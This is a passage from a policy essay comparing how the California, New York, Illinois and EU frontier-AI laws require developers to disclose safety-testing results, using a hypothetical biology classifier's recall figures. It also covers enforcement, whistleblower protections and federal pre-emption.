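The third item requires something close to a comparison of inherent risk with residual risk, and the second requires developers to state what would overturn the verdict. No American state requires either. A regulator with a complete model report should be able to follow the argument from safeguard to residual risk, or at least see where it fails.

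Signatories publish only a summary, with high-level descriptions of the risk results and mitigations, and they have to publish it only as far as is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can remove anything that would undermine a safeguard or expose sensitive commercial information. A developer that thinks publication would not reduce any risk can try to argue that it doesn't have to publish anything.

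The code handles changes to safeguards better than SB 53 does. In METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the code, a hypothetical developer repeats its full risk assessment whenever the assumptions behind its risk decision change materially. Loosening an important classifier would often count as such a change. The template also calls for a new assessment of the most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a more capable model is due within a month.

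California's SB 53 and the EU code both cover models that developers use internally, but Charnock and colleagues point out that neither specifies what developers should disclose about that use.

### One recall figure under four regimes

Suppose a developer's biology classifier catches 94% of harmful requests in testing, but only 70% of those disguised as clinical questions. The developer would prefer not to publish either figure.

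In California, the developer can write that it assessed biological risk, tested its safeguards and judged the result acceptable. If that is an honest summary of its assessment, the report probably complies with the law. But the developer can't falsely claim that the classifier performs equally well on all kinds of request.

The same report would be enough in New York, unless the new office adopts a rule that requires more. Starting in 2028, an auditor in Illinois may see both figures and could mention them in the audit report, but the developer may redact them from the published copy if it can justify this on grounds such as public safety. The state is also entitled only to the redacted version.

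The EU's AI Office is the reader most likely to see both figures, because a full model report includes the results of relevant evaluations and the limits of each mitigation. The public summary could describe the classifier in one sentence without giving any numbers.

| | Does the regulator get the figures? | Does the public? |
|---|---|---|
| California | Not required | Not required |
| New York | Not required, but a future rule could change this | Not required, but a future rule could change this |
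| Illinois | Only if the auditor reports them and the developer does not redact them | Same |
| EU, for signatories of the code | Probably | Not required |

The exception is that all three states require large developers to comply with their own frameworks, so a developer that promised 90% recall in its framework and then released a model with 80% would break the law. It could avoid this by lowering the figure before release, since a developer may change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A framework with no numbers carries the least legal risk.

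### Where things stand in December 2026

Enforcement has had little time to develop. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, the Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules for four months, and the New York and Illinois laws start in January. In all three states, only the attorney general can seek penalties for breaking the disclosure rules. California's first official summary of incidents is due on 1 January 2027. It will be anonymised and aggregated, so readers may not be able to tell which developer had which problem.

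It can be hard to establish that a developer has broken the law, as an accusation against Anthropic shows. The blog post described earlier argued that Anthropic had failed to publish a discussion of the risks of Mythos when its Responsible Scaling Policy required one. SB 53 penalises a large developer that breaks its own framework, but the Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary, and Anthropic has a separate framework for its legal duties. Even if the post is right, Anthropic broke the law only if its legal framework contained the same promise or if the company misled people about what it had done.

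Outsiders will rarely see enough to prove a violation, so enforcement depends heavily on employees reporting what they know. California protects staff who work on critical safety risks if they report violations or serious dangers to the authorities, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. New York's final law has no such protection, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

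The state laws may not last in their current form. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and called for a proposal for federal legislation to override them. An executive order can't repeal state laws, but Congress could override them, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. The effect on disclosure would depend on what replaced the state laws. California and New York already allow their agencies to accept equivalent federal rules on incident reporting, while Illinois requires any federal substitute to include independent audits.

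The White House has so far preferred a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These could improve safeguards inside the companies, but the accord is not legally enforceable. A company that ignored it would not be fined, though it would risk embarrassment and perhaps political trouble.

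### Do mandates improve disclosure?

The record of voluntary disclosure is the strongest evidence for mandates. California's legislators stated in SB 53 that not all developers were reporting consistently or sufficiently, and that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary. The law deals well with some of the excuses developers gave in 2025. Google's distinction between a preview and a finished product would probably not help it under SB 53, because the law generally treats a model as deployed once the developer makes it available to others, whatever the developer calls the release. OpenAI said it published no safety report on GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". Under SB 53, that reason would hold only if the model fell outside the law's definition, which is based on computing power rather than on how the model compares with the company's best.

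Liability for false statements also helps. The economic argument for disclosure in the previous section assumes that sellers can stay silent but can't lie, and a ban on lying makes that assumption more realistic for AI developers.

A law that bans false statements but requires no figures can make system cards vaguer. "Our classifier caught 94% of harmful requests" could later be proved wrong, for example because the test set contained errors, while "We maintain robust safeguards" carries almost no legal risk. A cautious lawyer will prefer the second sentence, and the good-faith exception may not reassure a company that wants to avoid a lawsuit altogether. The legislators asked for standardised reporting, but the law they passed does not standardise the content readers would need to compare two developers' safeguards.

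A related worry is that developers who used to publish long cards out of pride or competition could switch to the legal minimum of four short summaries. OpenAI and Anthropic don't seem to have done this, since their 2026 cards are still long, although both published long cards before any law required them. For developers that published little, even the minimum is an improvement.

The cost argument seems weaker. SB 53's main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, an existing system card can satisfy the release requirement, and developers presumably measure their classifiers already. Illinois's audits will cost more, but they may also change behaviour in advance, since Charnock and colleagues cite research that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit. The more serious burden is on staff time just before a launch, which Greenblatt warned about. SB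 53 partly avoids this by requiring summaries of internal risks quarterly, but those summaries are confidential, so the public gains little from the better timing.

Fines are a small part of the incentive in the United States. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is less than an hour's revenue, while an EU fine of 3% could reach $300 million. The California Legislature cut SB 53's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed assessments of internal risk from what developers would have to publish. An earlier draft would have required annual audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis. New York's amendment also cut its fines, which had been $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

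Larger fines would do little about vague cards, though, because a vague card can be legal. Requiring developers to publish a few specific facts would help more: which access routes lack a safeguard, recall and false-positive rates on a described test, and how many hours outside testers spent. A developer could still redact a dangerous detail, but it would have to tell readers that it had done so and why. New York's office could propose such a list as soon as its powers take effect in January.
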